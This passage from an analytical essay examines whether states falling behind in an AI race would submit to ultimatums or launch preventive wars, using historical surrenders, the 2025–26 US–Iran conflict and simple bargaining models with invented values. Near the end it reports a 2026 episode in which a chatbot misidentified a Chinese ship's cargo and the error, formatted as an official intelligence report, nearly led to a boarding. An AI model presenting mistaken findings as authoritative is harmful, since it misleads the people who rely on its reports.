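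Historians still disagree about what finally led Japan to surrender. Robert Pape, in *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993), gives the atomic bombs little weight, because Japan's leaders had already tolerated the burning of their cities. He thinks they gave in when the blockade and the Soviet attack convinced them that they could not defend the home islands. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), considers the Soviet attack the most important cause, because it ended Tokyo's hope that Moscow would mediate. Richard Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), puts more weight on the bomb, which suggested that the United States could destroy Japan without the invasion that Japan's army planned to defeat. Sadao Asada argued in 1998 that the bomb also let the army save face by blaming defeat on enemy science.

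The two shocks came within three days of each other, so there isn't enough evidence to fully separate their effects. Hirohito's explanations don't settle it either. His public broadcast on 15 August mentioned the bomb but not the Soviet attack, while his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet attack but not the bomb. But Pape, Hasegawa and Frank all describe leaders who gave in when a particular plan for avoiding total defeat stopped making sense, not simply because many people were dying. For a state that is behind in the race today, the equivalent plan is nuclear retaliation.

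Japan's surrender was also less unconditional than is often thought. The Potsdam Declaration listed terms and applied the words "unconditional surrender" to Japan's armed forces. Japan accepted on the understanding that the emperor would keep his prerogatives. US Secretary of State James Byrnes neither granted nor refused this condition, replying that the emperor's authority would be "subject to" the Allied supreme commander. According to Shoji, reports from neutral countries helped Tokyo interpret this reply. Japan's minister in Sweden, for example, cabled that the United States had overruled allies who wanted to abolish the throne. Hirohito told his worried army minister that he was confident the national polity would survive.

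In *Conditional Surrender*, Shuster and Shimodaira (2020) call the whole outcome a conditional surrender. It is a borderline case by the definition used here, because Japan had no agreed promise about the emperor but had good reason to expect that he would stay. Hirohito remained on the throne until his death in 1989. A great power that had nearly run out of ways to resist therefore submitted only once its leaders thought they would keep what they valued most.

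Shoji thinks the principle of unconditional surrender made the war much harder to end. The Allies had adopted it partly to reassure one another. According to *How do wars end*, from the French military research institute IRSEM, Roosevelt and Churchill wanted to placate Stalin, who was demanding a second front in Europe and who they feared might make a separate peace. A state leading in AI with no such partner to reassure would have one less reason to insist on unconditional surrender.

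### Submitting without a war

Czechoslovakia gave in twice. In September 1938 Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed at Munich that Czechoslovakia should hand its border regions to Germany. The government in Prague accepted and lost most of its fortifications. Hitler had said this was his last territorial demand in Europe.

Less than six months later, on the night of 14 March 1939, President Emil Hácha travelled to Berlin. After one in the morning, Hitler told him that the German army would invade at dawn, and Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha, who had a weak heart, collapsed, and Hitler's doctor revived him with an injection. Shortly before four he signed a declaration that placed the fate of the Czech people in Hitler's hands. German troops met almost no resistance. Hitler promised the Czechs autonomy under a German "protector", but they got very little, and Germany later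 murdered nearly 80,000 of the territory's Jews. Hácha stayed on as a figurehead and died in a Prague prison in 1945, after the liberated country arrested him.

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union pressed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania into treaties that promised to respect their sovereignty but let it station tens of thousands of troops on their soil. In June 1940 the Soviet Union demanded that all three countries form new governments and admit more troops, and gave them only hours to reply. All three accepted, and by August it had annexed them. The presidents of Estonia and Latvia died in Soviet custody. Lithuania's president, who had wanted at least some armed resistance, fled abroad.

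Finland refused the Soviet demands it received that same autumn. Stalin wanted to move the border away from Leningrad, take several islands and lease a naval base, and he offered a larger but much emptier piece of territory in exchange. The offer looked moderate, but the Finns doubted it would be the last, although their foreign minister also thought Stalin was bluffing. The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November 1939 and set up a puppet government for the country it expected to occupy. Finland held out for 105 days. About 25,000 of its soldiers died, and it gave up roughly a tenth of its territory, more than Stalin had originally asked for, but it kept its independence.

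Finland was in a better position to resist than the Baltic states or Hácha's Czechoslovakia, so courage alone doesn't explain why it fought. The Baltic governments had to decide with Soviet garrisons already inside their borders, and Hácha had to decide without the fortifications that his predecessor had given up at Munich. Finland had made no such concession, and it had forests, lakes and a prepared defensive line between its cities and the Red Army. Its leaders could reasonably hope that fighting would leave them better off than surrendering.

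### Iran since June 2025

Iran's government is the most recent to refuse a demand for unconditional surrender. President Donald Trump first made the demand on 17 June 2025, five days into an Israeli air campaign. He added that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei was an easy target whom the United States would not kill, "at least not for now" (Madhani and Megerian, *Trump says the US knows where Iran’s Khamenei is hiding*, 2025). Khamenei answered the next day that Iran was "not one to surrender" (Bloomberg Government, *Khamenei Tells US That Iran Won’t Surrender to Israel*, 2025). American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites a few days later, and the fighting stopped soon afterwards without a surrender.

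The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The strikes killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him, according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). On 6 March Trump repeated that he would accept only unconditional surrender, followed by the choice of "GREAT & ACCEPTABLE" leaders. He had already called Mojtaba "a lightweight", according to FDD's *Trump Demands Tehran Regime’s ‘Unconditional Surrender’* (2026).

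Iran lost much of its navy and many of its missile facilities, but it closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil, and attacked energy sites around the Gulf. *Trump demanded unconditional surrender. Iran forced a deal* (Stephen, 2026) argues that after 40 days of fighting, the economic damage had given Iran enough leverage to bargain. Trump said in June that he had not wanted an "economic catastrophe". On 17 June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum that ended an American blockade, reopened the strait and offered Iran a broad waiver on oil sanctions, according to *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (ABC News, 2026). When an interviewer told Trump that this didn't look like unconditional surrender, he replied that it "really probably is" (Luciano, 2026, *Trump Claims He Got ‘Unconditional Surrender’ From Iran*), which suggests that leaders who make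 a huge demand also need ways to save face.

The agreement lasted less than a month. The United States wanted Iran to accept nuclear limits and inspections before receiving its money and sanctions relief, and Iran wanted the opposite order. RUSI's *The Peace That Was Not One* expresses doubt that sixty days of talks could have created the trust the two governments lacked. New American strikes began on 7 July, and Trump reinstated the blockade six days later. Each government accused the other of breaking the agreement first, and Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) gives both versions.

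On 4 December, with the blockade still in place, Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, called the country's seven conditions non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The conditions are unpublished, but most observers think they include compensation, an end to sanctions and a guarantee against further attacks, according to Ackerman (2026) in *Iran To Trump*, a newsletter fiercely critical of the war. Rezaei also wants Trump to act on some of them before any talks. Ackerman attributes this demand to Iran's experience with Trump, who abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 and, in the Iranian view, this year's memorandum as well.

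Iran's foreign minister told the state broadcaster that Iran's enemies had gone from demanding unconditional surrender to seeking unconditional negotiations (Press TV's *Iran FM* (2026)). He was boasting, but Trump did settle in June for much less than he had demanded in March. In the war's first 40 days, a government without nuclear weapons withstood the world's strongest air force, the death of its leader and an explicit demand for unconditional surrender. It held out partly because it could still hurt its enemies and partly because nobody had invaded. A leading state with an automated army might also invade, so the case is better evidence about air power and threats than about what robots could do on the ground.

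Killing leaders can leave nobody in office who wants to surrender, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's idea of drones that threaten every opposing leader. Khamenei didn't give in when threatened, and when he was killed, his son replaced him. Ackerman writes that the strikes also killed officials who had spent 15 years arguing for better relations with the United States, which left the hardliners in control.

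### What the loser can still sell

*Strategic Surrender* (1958), by the RAND researcher Paul Kecskemeti, is the classic study of decisions to surrender. It draws on the defeats of France, Italy, Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Senator Stuart Symington mistook it for a study of how the United States might surrender, and Congress banned spending public money on such research, according to Military Wiki.

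Kecskemeti treated surrender as a trade. A state that has lost the war usually still has some forces, and the winner would rather avoid the last battles, so the loser can offer to stop fighting in return for something, such as its survival as a state. *Concluding a War*, a review of the book, calls Japan in July 1945 a "textbook case". Japan still had millions of men under arms, and the United States expected heavy losses in an invasion. Kecskemeti added that a loser may also quit if it believes its "core values will not suffer" even when the winner gets its way completely. This fits the reassurance Hirohito drew from the reports from Sweden and Switzerland.

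A state with a working nuclear arsenal has more to bargain with than any of Kecskemeti's four losers did. The leading state should be willing to offer a great deal to disarm a rival that can still destroy a dozen cities, perhaps including a guaranteed border, a share of the wealth from AI, and safety for the rival's leaders. The two sides might well reach such a settlement, but it wouldn't be an unconditional surrender. The arsenal would be less useful in bargaining if the leading state were learning to disable it. A leader who expected his missiles to be useless in a year would have a reason to trade them away now, but also a reason to use them, or at least threaten to.

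### What happens to the leader

A leader deciding whether to surrender may care most about what will happen to him afterwards. In *War and Punishment*, the political scientist Goemans compares democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but most people have no part in it. A democratic leader who loses a war will probably lose office but not his life. A dictator can often survive a modest defeat by suppressing his opponents. The leader of a mixed regime risks exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat, and a disastrous defeat adds little to that risk. He therefore has little to lose by fighting on in the hope that his luck will turn, which Goemans calls a "gamble for resurrection". Wars that such regimes are losing tend to last longer and kill more people.

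By this reasoning, a dictatorship such as China's might accept limits on its AI if its leaders could present them at home as a bargain between equals. Unconditional surrender would be a disastrous defeat under any political system, and the victor could add its own punishments. In the extreme case, Hitler responded to certain defeat in March 1945 by ordering the destruction of Germany's own industry and infrastructure. Shoji quotes him as saying that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too. Germany's commanders surrendered only after he killed himself.

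Later leaders have seen that those who give way can still be killed. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels killed him in 2011 during a revolt that NATO supported from the air. Others fared better. Hirohito reigned for decades after Japan's surrender, and Haiti's rulers received an amnesty in 1994. A leading state that threatened to kill a rival's leader would therefore also need to offer him somewhere safe to go.

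### Whether the victor will keep its word

*How Wars End* (Reiter 2009) explains the end of wars by what each side has learned about its enemy's strength and determination, and by whether it fears that the enemy will break a settlement. That fear can lead a winning state to demand total victory, since an enemy whose government has been replaced or whose country has been annexed can't start the war again. By Reiter's count, which includes annexations and regime changes imposed by the victor, about a quarter of all wars between 1815 and 1992 ended in total victory.

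Distrust also affects the losing side. In a summary of the book for the website Rorotoko, Reiter asks why the Confederacy rejected Abraham Lincoln's peace terms in February 1865, when it had clearly lost the American Civil War. Lincoln's terms would have ended the Confederacy and slavery, so Confederate leaders had little to gain from accepting early. A state facing a superintelligent rival would fear that even generous terms would not last. Hitler's promise at Munich lasted less than six months, and the Soviet promise to the Baltic states lasted about nine.

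In a review of Reiter's book, the political scientist Slantchev notes that if total victory is the only sure cure for distrust, most wars should end in it, but about three-quarters do not. Reiter's explanations include a guarantee by a third country and the capture of something, such as strategic territory, that leaves the enemy less able to fight again. Slantchev finds these reasonable but asks why states would need a war to arrange them. In a race to superintelligence, the lagging state's largest data centres could serve as the strategic territory. Losing them would make that state less dangerous, and the leading state might demand nothing else. A guarantee is harder to imagine, because no guarantor could restrain a state strong enough to dominate every other.

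### A threshold for giving in

A simple formula combines these considerations. Set the value of the status quo at 1 for the leader who is deciding, the value of submission at s and the value of being attacked at w. If he refuses, he gets w if the leading state carries out its threat and 1 if it does not. Let p be his estimate of the chance that it will. Refusing is then worth pw + (1 − p), and submitting is better when s exceeds this. Rearranged, he should submit if

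p > (1 − s)/(1 − w).

This is the rival's half of the bargaining model in the previous section, except that an attack can now leave the country with something. If being attacked is worth nothing to the leader (w = 0), he accepts a demand that leaves him 0.7 only if he believes the chance of attack if he refuses is above 30 per cent. For a demand that leaves him 0.1, he must believe it is above 90 per cent. The values in the table are again invented.

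| Demand | Value of submitting (s) | Chance needed if w = 0 | Chance needed if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede a minor dispute | 0.95 | 5% | 6% |
| Accept limits on AI | 0.7 | 30% | 38% |
| Give up nuclear weapons | 0.4 | 60% | 75% |
| Surrender without terms | 0.1 | 90% | No chance is high enough |

In the bottom right cell, submission is worse than being attacked, so even a certain attack would not justify submitting. Finland's leaders may have been in this position if they thought they would lose their country by making the first concession. Hácha was near the opposite corner. He was sure the attack was coming because German troops had already entered one Czech city, and he expected Prague to burn if he refused.

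Doubtful promises lower s, the value a leader places on giving in. Suppose the leading state asks only for limits on AI, and accepting them is worth 0.7 to its rival's leader if no further demands follow. If he thinks there is an even chance that the leading state will later take everything and leave him with 0.1, the offer is worth only 0.4 to him. The chance he needs to believe in before accepting then doubles, from 30 to 60 per cent. A demand for AI limits alone could therefore meet almost as much resistance as a demand for his warheads.

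A surviving deterrent lowers p instead. Suppose the leader sees a 40 per cent chance that the leading state can destroy all his missiles. He thinks it would attack with 80 per cent probability if it could, but with only 5 per cent if it couldn't. His overall estimate is then 35 per cent (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05), which is just enough for him to accept reliable limits on AI but far below the 90 per cent needed for surrender. Even if he became certain that his missiles were useless, his estimate would rise only to 80 per cent. To surrender, he would also have to believe that the leading state was ruthless enough to attack.

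The status quo may be getting worse anyway as the leading state pulls ahead. If refusing and being left alone is worth only 0.8, the formula becomes (0.8 − s)/(0.8 − w). With w = 0, the chance needed for a rival to accept limits on AI falls from 30 to 12.5 per cent, but the chance needed for it to surrender falls only from 90 to 87.5 per cent. A growing lead could therefore make a rival much more willing to bargain but only slightly more willing to surrender.

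Leaders don't decide whether to surrender by plugging numbers into a formula, least of all just after a collapse. *National Will to Fight*, by McNerney, Connable and colleagues, uses 15 variables to explore why governments keep fighting or stop. The formula also assumes one decision-maker. When several people have to agree, as in Tokyo, the person hardest to convince sets the threshold unless someone can overrule him.

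### Proving an untested capability

The leading state also has to convince its rival that its AI can do what the state claims. The United States faced a similar problem in 1945. In June, a group of scientists working on the atomic bomb proposed demonstrating it in an uninhabited place first. A panel of senior physicists could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and officials worried that the bomb might fail in front of the Japanese.

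Even three days after Hiroshima, Japan's leaders were making decisions with a mixture of true and false information about the bomb. Tokyo had sent the physicist Yoshio Nishina to find out whether it was atomic, and he confirmed that it was. The navy's chief of staff reasonably doubted that the Americans could have many more. The army minister passed on a captured pilot's claim that they had a hundred, which the pilot had invented under interrogation. The next bomb after Nagasaki was in fact more than a week away.

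Seeing the atomic bomb did not help Japan stop it, but many AI capabilities would lose their value once revealed. If the leading state switched off part of its rival's nuclear command network to prove that it could, the rival's engineers would look for the way in. If it published where the rival's submarines had been last month, the rival's navy would change their patrols and try to work out what had given them away. Landing a harmless drone in the rival president's office would be a vivid warning, but he might respond by moving to a bunker and authorizing his submarine commanders to fire without him. Switching off the network or landing the drone could also look like the beginning of an attack.

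Each demonstration would prove only one part of a disarming strike, which nobody can test as a whole. Even a successful demonstration would leave the rival's leader suspecting a trick. Suppose he initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other side can disarm him. He then sees a demonstration that would always succeed if the other side had the capability, and that it could fake one time in ten if it did not. By Bayes' rule, his estimate should rise to about 71 per cent (0.2 divided by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). If the chance of faking it were three in ten, his estimate should rise only to about 45 per cent. AI that was good at deception would make fakes more likely, so the leading state's demonstrations would be less convincing if its AI had that skill.

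A state could try to get around the problem in three ways, though none is very good. If it had several independent ways of reaching its rival's missiles, it could reveal one and keep the rest secret. It could use the capability on a weaker country, but a rival that saw it work against North Korea might still doubt that it would work against its own submarines. Or it could set a deadline shorter than the time needed for countermeasures. If those took three months, a demand that expired in two weeks would run out while the capability still worked. But the rival's experts would then have only two weeks to confirm what they had seen, and its leaders would have to decide whether to surrender before the experts had finished.

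### What favours submission and what favours defiance

The conditions below come from the cases and theories above.

| | Submission more likely | Defiance more likely |
|---|---|---|
| The demand | Limited, and leaves what the leaders value most | Takes the state or the regime itself |
| The victor's promises | Specific, with benefits delivered early | The victor has broken earlier ones |
| The leader's future | A safe exit or continued office | Prison or death either way |
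| The threat | Visible, verified and immediate | Untested, or possibly a bluff |
| Means of hurting the victor | Lost or about to be lost | Still working |
| Earlier concessions | Enemy forces already inside the country | Defences intact |
| Who decides | One person who can overrule the rest | Several people who must all agree, or officers who may not obey |
| Outside help | None expected | Allies may intervene |

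Some conditions matter more than others. Iran could expect little outside help, its navy was badly damaged and the threat was entirely visible, but it could still close a strait and had no reason to trust the promises. China or Russia could do the victor far more harm, and the demand they faced would be neither limited nor softened by promises. North Korea comes closer to the left-hand column, since one man decides and a state with a large AI lead might be able to find his missiles. But Kim Jong Un would still have to believe that someone intended to keep him alive, and he knows that Gaddafi was killed years after giving up his nuclear weapons program.

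## Why might a state that is falling behind go to war instead?

A government that expects an ultimatum in two years can attack now, while its army still has a chance and its missiles still work. Germany and Japan both reasoned roughly this way in the twentieth century, before wars they went on to lose. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wanted a war soon because he expected Russia to finish rearming within two or three years. In 1941 an American embargo was draining Japan's oil reserves and the United States was building a much larger fleet, so Japan's naval leaders thought their chances would only get worse.

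### Does the rising state attack, or the declining one?

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in 1958 and tested it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their account, the dominant state sets international rules that suit it. A rising state that has done well under those rules may be content to keep them, but a dissatisfied one becomes dangerous as its power nears the dominant state's, because it then has a real chance of winning a war to change them. Organski and Kugler found that since 1860 major wars among the strongest powers broke out only when one was overtaking another, though about half of the overtakings did not lead to war.

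The theory is based on a handful of cases, and once a state has started a war, it's easy to decide that it was dissatisfied. The theory also doesn't clearly explain why a rising state would fight now, since it will usually be in a better position to fight if it waits another ten years.

Graham Allison of Harvard popularised a similar idea in *Destined for War* (2017). He named it after the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the war of 431 BC on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison counted 16 cases in 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Critics dispute many of these cases, and the historian Donald Kagan had argued decades earlier that Athens was not gaining power in the years before its war with Sparta. Allison includes Japan in 1941 among the 12, although the American economy was about five times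 as large and Japan was not about to overtake it. He treats Germany before 1914 as a rising power challenging Britain, but Moltke was worried about Russia. The figure of 12 in 16 depends too much on Allison's choice of cases to be used as the odds of a war between the United States and China.

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the declining state usually starts the war, and is most likely to do so when its leaders expect a steep decline that they can't stop. It must still be strong enough to have a chance of winning. When there are several great powers, it needs to be much stronger than each of the others because it may have to fight more than one. A declining state with only one rival great power might attack even if it is the weaker of the two.

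However, most declining powers don't start major wars. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the rankings, and found that it usually responded by cutting its commitments. The Soviet Union, for example, was falling further behind the United States in the 1980s and had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but it withdrew from Eastern Europe without a fight.

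The theories lead to opposite predictions about how an American victory in the AI race would affect the risk of war. China has been the rising power for four decades, but it would become the declining one if the United States pulled far ahead in AI. Power transition theory implies that this would make war less likely, because the two countries would be moving away from parity. Copeland's reasoning implies that it would make war more likely, at least until China no longer had a chance of winning.

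### A bargain that nobody can enforce

War is destructive, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave one reason they sometimes fail, the commitment problem, in which a declining state can't hold a rising one to its promises. Robert Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that a large and rapid shift in power can cause a war even if both governments know all the facts, because nothing the rising state can hand over today makes up for what the declining state will lose later.

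A simple version uses three numbers. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 every year, and each year counts for *d* times as much as the one before. With *d* = 0.9, the whole future is worth 10 (1 divided by 1 − *d*). If the declining state fights now, it has a chance *p* of winning and keeping everything from then on. The war reduces what it gets by *c* every year, whoever wins, because ruined cities take a long time to recover. Fighting is therefore worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

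If it doesn't fight, it will have no bargaining power from next year and will get nothing. The best the rising state can offer is all of this year's stakes, which are worth 1. The declining state fights if war is worth more than that, which simplifies to

*p* − *c* > 1 − *d*.

With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.9, the state fights if the cost of war, *c*, is below 0.4. At *c* = 0.2, war is worth 3, so it fights. At *c* = 0.45, war is worth only 0.5, so it takes its one good year, which is worth 1, and accepts that it will have nothing afterwards.

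Anything that makes a preventive war too dangerous makes submission more attractive. For example, the leading state's nuclear weapons could deter its rival until it was too late to attack. The rival would then be at peace but much weaker when the ultimatum arrived. A low risk of preventive war is therefore not evidence that lagging states would keep their independence.

This conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one or two of them. The values are invented.

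| Assumptions | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs 0.2 a year | 3 | 1 | Fights |
| War costs 0.45 a year | 0.5 | 1 | Yields |
| War costs 0.2, but leaders care less about the future (*d* = 0.6) | 0.75 | 1 | Yields |
| War costs 0.2, but victory only delays the rival by three years | −0.6 | 1 | Yields |
| War costs 0.2, but the state can still secure a quarter of the stakes later | 3 | 3.25 | Keeps the peace without submitting |
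| War costs 0.45, and the loser suffers (−0.2 a year) with or without a war | −0.5 | −0.8 | Fights |

The fifth row shows what might happen if the lagging state's nuclear deterrent survives. Because the state won't be helpless later, it has less reason to attack and doesn't have to submit. Making an attack less likely therefore makes submission more likely only if the deterrent is going to fail. In the last row, the leaders expect prison or death if they submit, so they fight even though they expect the war to be a disaster.

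A fast decline is also more likely to lead to war than a slow one. Suppose fighting would reduce what the declining state gets by 0.2 a year, and its chance of winning will drop from 50 to 40 per cent in a single year. War now is worth 3 to it (10 × 0.3). Peace is worth at most 2.8 (1 + 9 × 0.2), because even if it got everything in the first year, it could secure only 0.2 a year afterwards. It therefore fights. If its chance falls by only 5 points a year, the rising state can keep the peace by giving it 0.75 of the stakes in the first year, 0.70 in the second, and a little less each year after that. The declining state ends up with nothing, although in no year would it have done better by fighting. This closely resembles salami-slicing. An intelligence explosion that took months would therefore be much more likely to cause a war than a lead that grew over ten years, even if both ended in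 the same place.

The model also gives the declining state only two choices. A real government could look for allies, build more missiles, steal its rival's AI or rush to finish its own. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts the last of these, arguing that Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region" where each knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid of the other getting it first. If so, a desperate government would typically switch on an unfinished AI system.

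### Attacking on suspicion

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro objected in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that models like Powell's treat shifts in power as things that simply happen, when many result from a state's choices, such as building a nuclear weapon. If a rival can see the project and destroy it without unacceptable losses, the threat of an attack should persuade the state not to start, so there is no war. They argue that preventive wars happen because the rival can't be sure what the state is building. A state may be tempted to build a weapon in secret, and its rival may attack on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was partly meant to stop weapons programmes that Iraq had already ended.

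Suppose, using the numbers above, that the lagging state doesn't know whether its rival's AI project will succeed. If the project fails, the lagging state keeps getting half of the stakes every year, worth 5 in total. If the project succeeds, it gets at most 1. With a war worth 3, it attacks only if it believes success is more than 50 per cent likely. If it finds a way to attack that loses it only 0.1 a year instead of 0.2, it attacks at anything above 25 per cent. Even if its estimate were accurate, a government that attacked at that threshold would be attacking a project that would have failed anyway three times out of four.

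Debs and Monteiro's second mechanism fits AI well, but their first is hard to apply. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what is running inside it, and companies keep their best methods and models secret. American companies also have commercial reasons to build better AI, so a foreign government can't easily tell whether a project is meant to achieve dominance or attract customers. It could therefore attack a harmless project. It could also wait until an attack was too late, because its leader would find it hard to justify a war over a project that might only produce a new chatbot.

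### The attack on China that the United States decided against

The United States seriously considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In 2000, the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be one of the gravest dangers the country faced. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop the programme or tolerate American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

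Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main argument against an attack. He thought a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the balance of power, since the United States had thousands. An attack might miss some of the facilities, and China could rebuild the rest. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the fallout showed that China had used enriched uranium, so the United States had misunderstood the programme it had considered destroying.

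In 1969, during its border conflict with China, the Soviet Union asked American officials how they would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China had a small nuclear arsenal by then, and the Soviet Union did not carry out the strike. States have since bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. No state has launched a major attack on a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme.

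The American decision is only partly reassuring about AI. Robert Johnson's point about rebuilding (the fourth row of the table) probably applies even more strongly to AI, because engineers can copy a trained model to another site before an attack. His point about the balance of power doesn't apply, because he could tell the president that the United States would stay far ahead of a China with the bomb, while an adviser in Beijing who believed that American superintelligence was a year away could not give China's leaders a similar assurance.

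### Reasons to expect an attack over AI, and reasons for doubt

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung are fairly sceptical that a lagging state would attack. Because superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, they think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's AI programme. Finally, the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless. For this last doubt, they cite a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND on preventive attack.

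They also argue that states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States was prepared to take that risk during the Cuban missile crisis over a shift in the balance of power.

The first of their doubts is getting weaker. By November 2026, President Trump was discussing superintelligence in public and worrying that it might be "too super" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Their doubt about whether an attack would work is more durable. Before an intelligence explosion began, a leader could hope it would never happen. By the time it was obvious, the rival might already have better defences and copies of its models in many places. A leader who wanted to attack in time would therefore have to act on a forecast, and AI forecasts have changed by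 years within a few months.

The strongest reason to doubt that a state falling behind would start a full-scale war is the damage it would suffer. If China destroyed most American data centres, the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese cities, or at least Chinese data centres. In the model, *c* would be very high, and China would yield if it expected a tolerable life afterwards. More limited attacks, such as sabotaging the data centres through their software, are more plausible because they might not start a war, which is the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

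Rendall and his co-authors point out that Aschenbrenner's plan for an American victory seems to assume that China will let it happen. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. They call this "a tall order". This is a weakness in his argument, though he could reply that China would be too deterred to attack. That reply is consistent with the model, but it relies on nuclear deterrence, which he expects superintelligence to defeat. The threat of American missiles would have to keep deterring China even as the United States learned to stop China's missiles.

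AI might also help with the underlying problem, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AGI might let countries make binding commitments. If the leading state could permanently guarantee its rival a quarter of the stakes, the effect would be the same as in the fifth row of the table, and neither side would need a war. For example, the two countries might jointly build a system that controlled the largest data centres and kept to an agreed division. But the lagging state would have to trust a machine that it couldn't fully inspect and that its rival probably understood better. The arrangement would be easier to trust if the countries made it early, while neither was far ahead.

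### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could be partly about AI. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. The United States would be less willing to give up its main source of chips, and China would have one more reason to cut off that supply.

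For China, a blockade of Taiwan would have some advantages over attacking American data centres. It would not involve an attack on American soil, and Beijing has a long-standing claim to the island that is unrelated to AI. A blockade would also hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, since American export controls already limit how many of the best chips China can get.

A blockade would be a slow way to stop an intelligence explosion, though, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. If American computing power would otherwise have doubled in the next year, a complete cut-off of new chips would leave the United States with half of what it had expected. That would still be about five times as much as China, if the two countries' shares were the same as in May 2025. A blockade would therefore be most useful several years before the decisive moment, when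 China's leaders would be least sure that they needed it. It would also risk war with the United States. Chip supply alone seems unlikely to make China attack, but it could easily make both governments more stubborn in a crisis that began for some other reason.

### The Chinese ship

Two states can also stumble into a war that neither has chosen. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an episode from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a false intelligence report, produced using AI, claimed that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

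According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, which made it look as reliable as any other, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials reexamined the report and discovered the mistake. They called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

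The story comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article for The Intercept, suggests that the incident could have led to human extinction.

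An American mistake could lead to war with China, but earlier mistakes suggest this is unlikely. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing, and the United States refused to apologise. In 1999 American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. China was furious both times but did not respond with force. It was much weaker then and might react differently today, but boarding a cargo ship would still be several steps away from nuclear war.

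The episode is better evidence about how AI errors spread. People were involved at every stage, from the analyst to the aircraft crews, and the false report nearly got past all of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, cited by jacquesthibs, said Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their November 2026 meeting that humans should stay involved in military decisions. A rule like that would not have prevented this mistake, because the people involved trusted the machine.

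Errors of this kind would be more dangerous during a rapid shift in power. A Chinese leader who thought the United States was about to become unbeatable might see the seizure of a ship as the first move, and would have less reason to wait for an explanation. Rendall and his co-authors expect other sources of confusion. Governments can count missiles but have no good way to measure AI capability, so each side may overestimate its own strength. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Some weaker states might automate their nuclear launches, leaving nobody to catch a false report.

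### Do China's leaders think they are in this race?

A state will launch a preventive war over superintelligence only if its leaders believe that superintelligence is coming and will be decisive. Trump himself has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Americans often assume that Chinese leaders believe this too. The public evidence from China seems to suggest otherwise. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that American actors have constructed almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance.

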